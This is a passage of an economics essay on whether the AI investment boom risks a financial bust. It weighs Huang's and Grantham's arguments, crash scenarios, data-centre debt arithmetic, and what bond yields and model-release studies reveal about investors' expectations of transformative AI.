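The danger zone for financial crises has a different threshold: business debt must rise by at least nine percentage points of GDP in three years during a share boom. Chancellor quotes a Reuters report that borrowers issued $625 billion of debt tied to AI and data centres in 2025, about 2% of American GDP. Three years at that rate would add about six points, or less if some of the money replaced older loans. AI borrowing alone would therefore not have put the United States in the danger zone at the 2025 pace, but borrowing has grown since then, and other companies borrow too.

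### Huang's case that this time is different

Jensen Huang told Axios in July 2026 that the chip industry was not due for a bust because "the fundamental technology of computers is changing". Past chip booms followed consumer demand, which comes and goes. He argued that this one comes from building a new layer of infrastructure, comparable to roads and railroads, and that the industry needs to become five to ten times larger. Huang has an interest in this view because his company sells the chips, but his argument is still worth examining.

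Infrastructure is a poor example of safety, since railways and fibre-optic networks ruined many of their investors.

A better argument is that customers are using the AI chips that companies have installed. Nicholas Mersch, an analyst at the fund manager Purpose Investments, considers this the main difference from the dot-com years, when cables lay unused. Shortages of memory chips and computing power support his view. But full use of today's data centres is weak evidence that customers would use four times as much capacity, which is roughly what the country would have if companies finished the planned 183 gigawatts. Britain's established railways were also busy and profitable just before the new lines of the 1840s opened.

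Huang also thinks shortages make the boom safer. In an interview described in Ma (2026), *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang denies the chip boom will go bust soon*, he explained that companies can't get enough chips, land, power or construction workers, so supply will take longer to overtake demand. This is plausible for the industry as a whole, but delay is expensive for a company that has already borrowed, because it pays interest on a data centre that can't open until it has electricity. The investor Utkarsh Ahuja makes this point, noting that delays and higher interest rates can reduce returns even when demand is as strong as expected.

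Finally, Huang says that his customers are making money, and names Anthropic. According to The Week, Anthropic is barely profitable on one accounting measure and lost $80 billion on another. A significant share of its customers are young AI companies that depend on investors' money. The hyperscalers are very profitable, but largely because of businesses they had before the boom. Huang's case is therefore stronger on present demand than on who will be paying in five years. He accepts that a bust will come someday.

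### Grantham's case that it is the same

The investor Jeremy Grantham expects the AI boom to end in a bust, as earlier bubbles did. His firm, GMO, calls an asset a bubble when its price, after inflation, is two standard deviations above its long-term trend. Prices would rise that far about once in 44 years if yearly deviations were independent and followed a bell curve. GMO studied more than 300 such cases. Grantham writes that in the stock markets of large rich countries, every earlier bubble broke and prices fell fully back to trend, as they did in the United States after 1929, 1972 and 2000.

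The record is limited evidence because it contains few separate booms in large stock markets, and Grantham admits that American shares have not returned to trend since their peak in 2021. They fell by a quarter in 2022 and then recovered, and he attributes the recovery to the release of ChatGPT. He also found exceptions elsewhere, including oil after 1970 and the Indian stock market, where the trend itself had changed. If AI permanently raised the growth of profits, American shares could become another exception. His rule also doesn't specify when prices will return to trend, and an investor who sold in 2021 would have missed the whole AI boom.

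Lamont's view of the spending lies between Huang's and Grantham's. He calls it a "rational gamble", like drilling for oil, where companies may drill too many wells without being foolish. Lu Zhang, who runs the investment firm Fusion Fund, says large technology companies can't risk letting a competitor control computing power, so they have to invest. Sensible managers may therefore overbuild at their shareholders' expense, as they did in earlier booms.

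### How much damage a crash could do

In 2025 The Economist compared the AI boom with ten past bubbles to judge how harmful a crash would be. It considered what had started each boom, how much companies had invested, how long the assets lasted and who bore the losses. In its "rough-and-ready" ranking, AI came behind only the three great railway busts of the nineteenth century. The ranking covers only the damage a crash would do, not its likelihood.

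Some of the inputs to The Economist's ranking have since changed. At the time, American AI firms had invested 3% to 4% of a year's GDP over four years, compared with 15% to 20% for British railways in the 1840s. Spending 3.2% of GDP a year for eight years would add up to about 26% of a year's GDP. The Economist also expected the largest firms to pay for almost half of the data centres planned worldwide up to 2028 with cash, but debt has since become a larger source of funding. Both changes would probably make AI look more dangerous in a new ranking.

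Bloomberg Economics modelled a crash in which the S&P 500 falls by 20% (about half as far as in the dot-com bust), lenders demand higher interest and companies pause work on data centres. If this happened at the start of 2027, American growth that year would be 0.4% instead of about 2%, and the economy would shrink for two quarters in a row. World output would be $1.6 trillion lower in the first year, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *فقاعة الذكاء الاصطناعي.. كيف سيبدو الانهيار إذا تبخرت التوقعات*, which stresses that these are rough estimates for one scenario, not a forecast. Taiwan and South Korea, which make many of the chips, would suffer most.

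The modellers thought the result looked more like 2000 than 2008, with more defaults but no chain of failing banks. In their scenario, the Federal Reserve responds by cutting interest rates three or four times. Such cuts may be harder to make than they seemed when the model was run in June, because the Fed has since been raising rates to control inflation.

Dario Perkins of the research firm TS Lombard considered a larger crash, which would destroy $20 trillion of wealth, and still expected a mild downturn. This is hard to reconcile with Oxford Economics' estimate that consumers cut spending by 14 cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. If Americans bore the whole loss, they would spend $2.8 trillion less, around 9% of GDP. Foreigners own some of the shares, and people may adjust their spending over several years, but the drop in spending would have to be much smaller than this for the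 downturn to be mild. Falling imports of chips would offset part of the effect on American GDP, but the countries that make the chips would export less.

The Bank of England is more concerned about how losses might spread. In November 2026 it warned that a more severe fall in share prices could force investors to sell other assets, including government bonds, to repay their loans. Its warnings have grown more specific. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) said that about half of AI infrastructure spending over the next five years would need outside money, mostly debt. In July 2026 the Bank described AI share prices as "more stretched", according to AJ Bell's *Rapid AI advances raising financial stability risks* (2026). In November it still found them stretched on some measures, even after they had fallen, according to Reuters' *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing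 surges*.

The November falls had little effect on other markets, and the Bank considers British banks resilient. On the day it published the warning, it also set out plans to lower the capital British banks must hold, which would let them lend about £100 billion more, as Business Standard reported.

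## Whether faster growth would prevent a bust

Much faster growth could prevent a bust, because a larger economy could repay today's debts and earn the profits that today's share prices assume. It would do so only if the growth came before the debts fell due, if enough of it reached the companies that investors own, and if interest rates didn't rise enough to cancel the gain.

### When the revenue comes late

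Suppose a company borrows $10 billion for five years, at 8% interest, to build a data centre that should earn $3 billion a year after running costs. Payments of $2.5 billion a year would repay the loan and leave the company $0.5 billion a year.

The customers then arrive three years late. The company would probably default in the first year. If the lender instead let the unpaid interest build up, the debt would reach $12.6 billion after three years. Two years of full revenue would reduce it to $8.5 billion by the time the loan fell due. To repay everything on time, the company would have to earn $7.1 billion in each of those two years, more than twice what it had planned.

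The company could ask for a new loan, but its chips would be worn out by then. If the chips made up two-thirds of the original cost, replacing them would bring the total debt to about $15 billion. Another five years of revenue at $3 billion a year is worth only $12 billion at 8% interest, so even a lender who was certain of the revenue would refuse.

A new owner with no old debts could buy the building and power equipment for perhaps $2.4 billion, install new chips and make a good profit. The data centre would be busy and AI might be transforming the economy, but the first lender would have lost about $6 billion. Microsoft or Alphabet could avoid this by paying the interest from other profits while it waited for customers, but a company that only rents out AI computers has no other profits to draw on.

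### Growth that shareholders don't receive

Competition may pass most of the gains to users rather than shareholders, as it did with railways. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) mentions other ways shareholders could miss out. An AI developer may have promised to give away profits above some limit, a government may seize a company whose technology becomes too powerful, or the winning company may be private, so the public can't buy its shares.

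Fast growth has not reliably enriched shareholders. The finance professor Jay Ritter compared 16 countries from 1900 to 2002 and found that shareholders tended to earn less where income per person grew faster. New companies can capture much of the growth, and investors who expect growth may overpay for shares. But 16 countries are a small sample, and none of them grew at close to 30% a year.

High share prices may not mean that investors expect high profits on average. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026) models people who buy AI shares as insurance against AI making them poorer. They accept a low average return because the shares would pay off when they most needed the money, much as homeowners accept that fire insurance usually costs more than it pays out. If the model is right, AI shares could be expensive even if the most likely outcome is a loss. Chen, an economist at the US Federal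 Reserve, had AI systems write all of the paper except the preface.

### Why faster growth should raise interest rates

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. A bond that yields 5% when investors expect 2% inflation has a real yield of about 3%.

People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. Companies that expect fast growth also want to borrow to build factories and data centres. With less saving and more borrowing, real interest rates should rise.

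Suppose an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone once her spending has doubled. If she expects to spend 30% more next year, a dollar then is worth 1/1.3 as much to her as a dollar now, so she needs at least $1.30 back to lend one dollar. If she also wants another 1% for waiting, she will lend at a real interest rate of about 31%. If she expected her spending to grow by only 1%, she would lend at about 2%.

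Economists call the general version the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + m × g

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is the reward for waiting, g is the growth of spending per person, and m is the number of percentage points the interest rate rises for each extra point of growth. In the example m is 1, but it is higher if people strongly prefer to spend similar amounts every year.

Chow and colleagues estimated m by comparing changes in real interest rates with changes in professional forecasts of growth in many countries. Their estimates ranged from 0.2 to 1 and averaged 0.53. But changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the changes in real rates, so other influences can easily hide the effect of a modest rise in expected growth.

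### What higher interest rates do to a share

The share in the earlier example pays a $5 dividend that grows by 5% a year. At a required return of 8%, it is worth 5/(0.08 − 0.05), or $167. Suppose AI adds two percentage points to the growth of both the economy and this dividend, and investors still want the same extra return for holding shares instead of safe bonds.

| Rise in interest rates per point of growth (m) | Dividend growth | Required return | Share price |
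|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI raises growth | 5% | 8% | $167 |
| 0.5 | 7% | 9% | $250 |
| 1 | 7% | 10% | $167 |
| 2 | 7% | 12% | $100 |

If m is 1, the higher interest rate cancels the faster growth. Chow and colleagues' average estimate of m is close to 0.5, which would make the share 50% more valuable. They also cite a study of mortgages that implies an m of about 10. If m were 10, investors would require a return of 28%, and the share price would fall to $24.

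Companies may also fare very differently. If m is 1 and a company's dividends still grow by only 5%, its share price falls to $100. If an AI company's dividends grow by 9% instead, its share price rises to $500. Faster growth could therefore justify high share prices for a few AI companies and lower the value of most others.

### Whether bond investors expect explosive growth

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first proposed in an online post that real interest rates could show whether investors expect transformative AI. Rates should be high if investors expect explosive growth, and also if they think AI may kill everyone, since nobody would then need savings. Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth can raise or lower them and extinction would make shares worthless. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low in 2023, so the three economists concluded that either transformative AI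 was unlikely within that time or investors were badly underestimating it.

Halperin repeated the test in a Mercatus Center interview, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026). The thirty-year real interest rate in the United States was 2.75%, the highest in at least twenty years but far lower than it would be if investors were confident of 30% growth. He added that it would be hard to tell from interest rates whether investors expected 5% growth.

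Real rates near 3% are also compatible with a small chance of explosive growth. Consider a bond that will pay $100, adjusted for inflation, in thirty years. Suppose m is 1, and investors expect 2% growth for the next twenty years, after which they think a decade of 30% growth may begin.

| Chance of the explosive decade | Price of the bond today | Real yield |
|---|---|---|
| None | $41 | 3.0% |
| One in ten | $37 | 3.3% |
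| Even | $22 | 5.1% |
| Certain | $4 | 11.7% |

A one-in-ten chance of a growth explosion within thirty years barely changes the yield, because the bond keeps its full value in the other nine cases. Low yields are therefore good evidence that investors weren't confident of an explosion, but poor evidence that they had dismissed the possibility.

### How bonds react to new AI models

If good news about AI made investors expect faster growth, real yields should rise when a better model comes out. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. They found that long-term yields on US government bonds instead fell around these dates, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

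The falls came mainly around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus predicted that general AI would arrive sooner. In a simple model, the falls imply that an average release made investors expect spending to grow 0.05 percentage points a year more slowly, or see a slightly smaller chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance. Neither is an obvious response to good news about AI.

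Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations but can't tell from their data which is right. AI may make the owners of AI companies richer and leave the people who buy safe bonds worse off, so that those people save more. The owners may also save much of what they gain. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes Caleb Maresca on his model of the conflict between owners and other households. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, but the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. If this is right, low yields don't show that investors doubt the growth claim. But the low safe rate wouldn't mean that shareholders accept a low return, because the extra return they require rises from 6% to more than 20%.

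The type of model may matter too. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, found that yields fell after releases of closed models and rose after releases of open ones, which anyone can download, though there are few releases to compare. One possible reason for the difference is that investors expect open models to spread the gains more widely.

Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) studied a longer period in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*. Estimates of the neutral real rate in the United States, the rate investors expect once temporary shocks have passed, have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. Over the three-day periods around AI releases, however, the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about the government's budget explained about a fifth of the overall rise, and news from Federal Reserve meetings explained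 none of it.

They call the rise a puzzle. Investors also learn about AI on days without a model release, for example when a company announces a new data centre, so AI could still have contributed to the rise. The two studies are not fully independent, because Christensen and Rudebusch followed Andrews and Farboodi in using model releases to date AI news.

### The high yields of 2026

Yields rose much further in 2026. The yield on the ten-year US government bond rose from less than 4% in late February, when the war on Iran began, to a peak of 5.36% on 7 October, according to Bloomberg's *US 10-Year Yield Set for Historic Run Above 5% on Fed Cycle* (2026). Real yields, which exclude compensation for inflation, rose as well. By August the thirty-year real yield was around 3%, near an 18-year high, according to Robertson's *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets* (2026).

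In *Bond market may be pricing AI productivity gains as yields rise*, Yasmin (2026) reports that Jacob Manoukian of JPMorgan Private Bank suggested bond yields might have risen because investors expect an AI productivity boom. Yields could also have risen because the war disrupted oil and gas supplies and pushed up inflation, the Federal Reserve raised interest rates, and the US government was borrowing about 6% of GDP a year.

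AI companies were also borrowing heavily, which can raise yields whether or not AI raises growth, because a data centre has to be financed even if nobody ends up using it. The bank ING tried to separate these effects and estimated that AI caused about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. It attributed roughly 70% of AI's share to hopes of faster growth and 25% to corporate borrowing.

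If those proportions apply to the whole rise since February, growth hopes added about 0.2 percentage points to yields. If m is between 0.5 and 1, investors expected 0.2 to 0.4 points of extra growth a year. The median forecast in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* was similar, at half a point above the official one. Yields would have risen far more if investors had expected explosive growth.

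Federal Reserve officials disagree about how AI will affect American interest rates. Michael Barr, a governor, raised his estimate of the neutral real rate because of higher productivity. Kevin Warsh, the chair, expects AI to reduce costs and inflation, which would allow lower rates. Changes in bond yields can also be mistaken for changes in growth expectations. When AI shares fell in the autumn, the ten-year yield dropped to about 4.8% because investors bought government bonds for safety.

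High interest rates could end the boom even if demand for AI stays strong. Matt King, who runs the research firm Satori Insights, expects real yields to keep rising until they stop the borrowing that has been driving them up.

### Earlier claims that a pattern had ended

During booms, people have often said that the old rules no longer applied. Reinhart and Rogoff call this the "this-time-is-different syndrome" in *This Time Is Different* (2009), their history of eight centuries of financial crises. They describe it as the belief that crises happen to other people, in other countries and at other times, because one's own generation is smarter and has learned from past mistakes.

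The best-known example is Irving Fisher, a leading American economist, who said in mid-October 1929 that share prices had reached "what looks like a permanently high plateau". The crash began the next week, and by 1932 the Dow Jones index was 89% below its peak. Fisher had pointed to industrial research, new inventions and better management, and he was largely right about these. The economic historian Alexander Field later found that American productivity rose unusually fast between 1929 and 1941, even though output collapsed early in that period. The economists Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott have argued that shares were not overpriced in 1929.

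In the late 1990s many people believed in a "new economy", in which computers had permanently raised productivity growth and made recessions rarer. In *Dow 36,000* (1999), James Glassman and Kevin Hassett argued that shares were no riskier than bonds in the long run, so investors should accept a lower return on them. A lower required return means a higher price in the share formula, so they expected the Dow to more than triple within a few years. The Dow did not reach 36,000 until 2021. Productivity growth did speed up for about nine years, but investors in internet shares still lost money.

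The third famous case, the Great Moderation, involved no new technology. From the mid-1980s, American growth varied only about half as much from quarter to quarter as before. In 2003 the economist Robert Lucas said his profession had solved the problem of preventing depressions, and in 2004 Ben Bernanke attributed much of the calm to better monetary policy. They described the previous two decades correctly, but the worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed in 2008. The long calm may have contributed to it by making borrowing seem safe.

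Edward Chancellor, in his part of Grantham's article, quotes a newspaper from the British railway boom of 1836–37: "It is not the promoters, but the opponents of railways, who are madmen." Railway shares soon fell by half, though the writer was right about the railways. As in 1929 and the 1990s, the optimists were much closer to right about the technology than about share prices. So today's evidence that AI is useful does little to show that its investors will avoid a crash.

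### Claims that proved right

Some patterns do end. The Industrial Revolution ended a pattern of growth that had lasted thousands of years. Until the 1950s, American shares usually paid more in dividends than government bonds paid in interest, because investors wanted compensation for the risk. In 1958 bond yields rose above dividend yields, and many experienced investors expected this to reverse soon, but it took fifty years.

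Forecasters have also gone wrong by expecting the past to repeat. In 1943 the economist Paul Samuelson warned that the United States could face extraordinary unemployment when its soldiers came home and war production stopped. The fear was reasonable after the depression of the 1930s, but the country boomed.

GMO's exceptions, such as oil and Indian shares, were also lasting shifts. Grantham mentions only a few among more than 300 bubbles. If there were six, for example, they would make up about 2%. That share doesn't measure how often "this time is different" claims prove right, because GMO counted large price rises whether or not anyone had made such a claim.

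Nobody knows the true success rate, partly because failed claims are easier to remember. Fisher's remark is famous because the crash came days later. A correct claim usually has no such event to make it memorable, and within a generation it sounds like common sense. For example, few people are now surprised that bonds can yield more than shares. Reinhart and Rogoff were studying crises, so they found many confident claims that came before one. A fair count would require listing all such claims before anyone knew the outcome, as Hanson proposed for forecasts of unprecedented events.

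The successful cases suggest looking for a change in the causes behind a pattern. Oil producers gained control over supply, and India's economy became more capitalist. AI that replaced workers in nearly every task would be a comparably large change in what drives growth. It's harder to find such a change in what causes busts, since AI investors still borrow, compete and guess at future demand, much as railway investors did.

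### Crises in fast-growing economies

South Korea grew by 7% or more in most years between the 1960s and the mid-1990s but still had a financial crisis in 1997. Its banks had taken short-term loans from abroad, mostly in dollars, and lent the money to industrial groups for long-term projects. When foreign lenders refused to renew the loans, the country needed an international rescue. Output fell by about 5% in 1998. It grew by more than 10% in 1999, but by then banks and companies had already failed.

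Share prices can crash while the economy keeps growing. The main index in Shanghai lost more than 70% between October 2007 and October 2008, a year in which the Chinese economy grew by over 9%.

Fast growth and financial crises may partly have the same cause. In *Systemic Crises and Growth* (2008), Romain Rancière, Aaron Tornell and Frank Westermann found that countries with occasional financial crises grew faster on average than countries with steadier lending. They argue that risky lending pays for investment that cautious lenders would not fund, but sometimes ends in a crisis.

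None of these economies grew at close to 30% a year. At that rate, a loss equal to 10% of GDP would amount to only 5% of GDP in under three years, and tax revenue would probably rise fast enough to make rescues much more affordable. Explosive growth could therefore shorten the recovery from a crisis, but it would do little to stop a bank run. Depositors can empty a bank within days, while an economy growing by 30% a year expands by only about 0.5% in a week.
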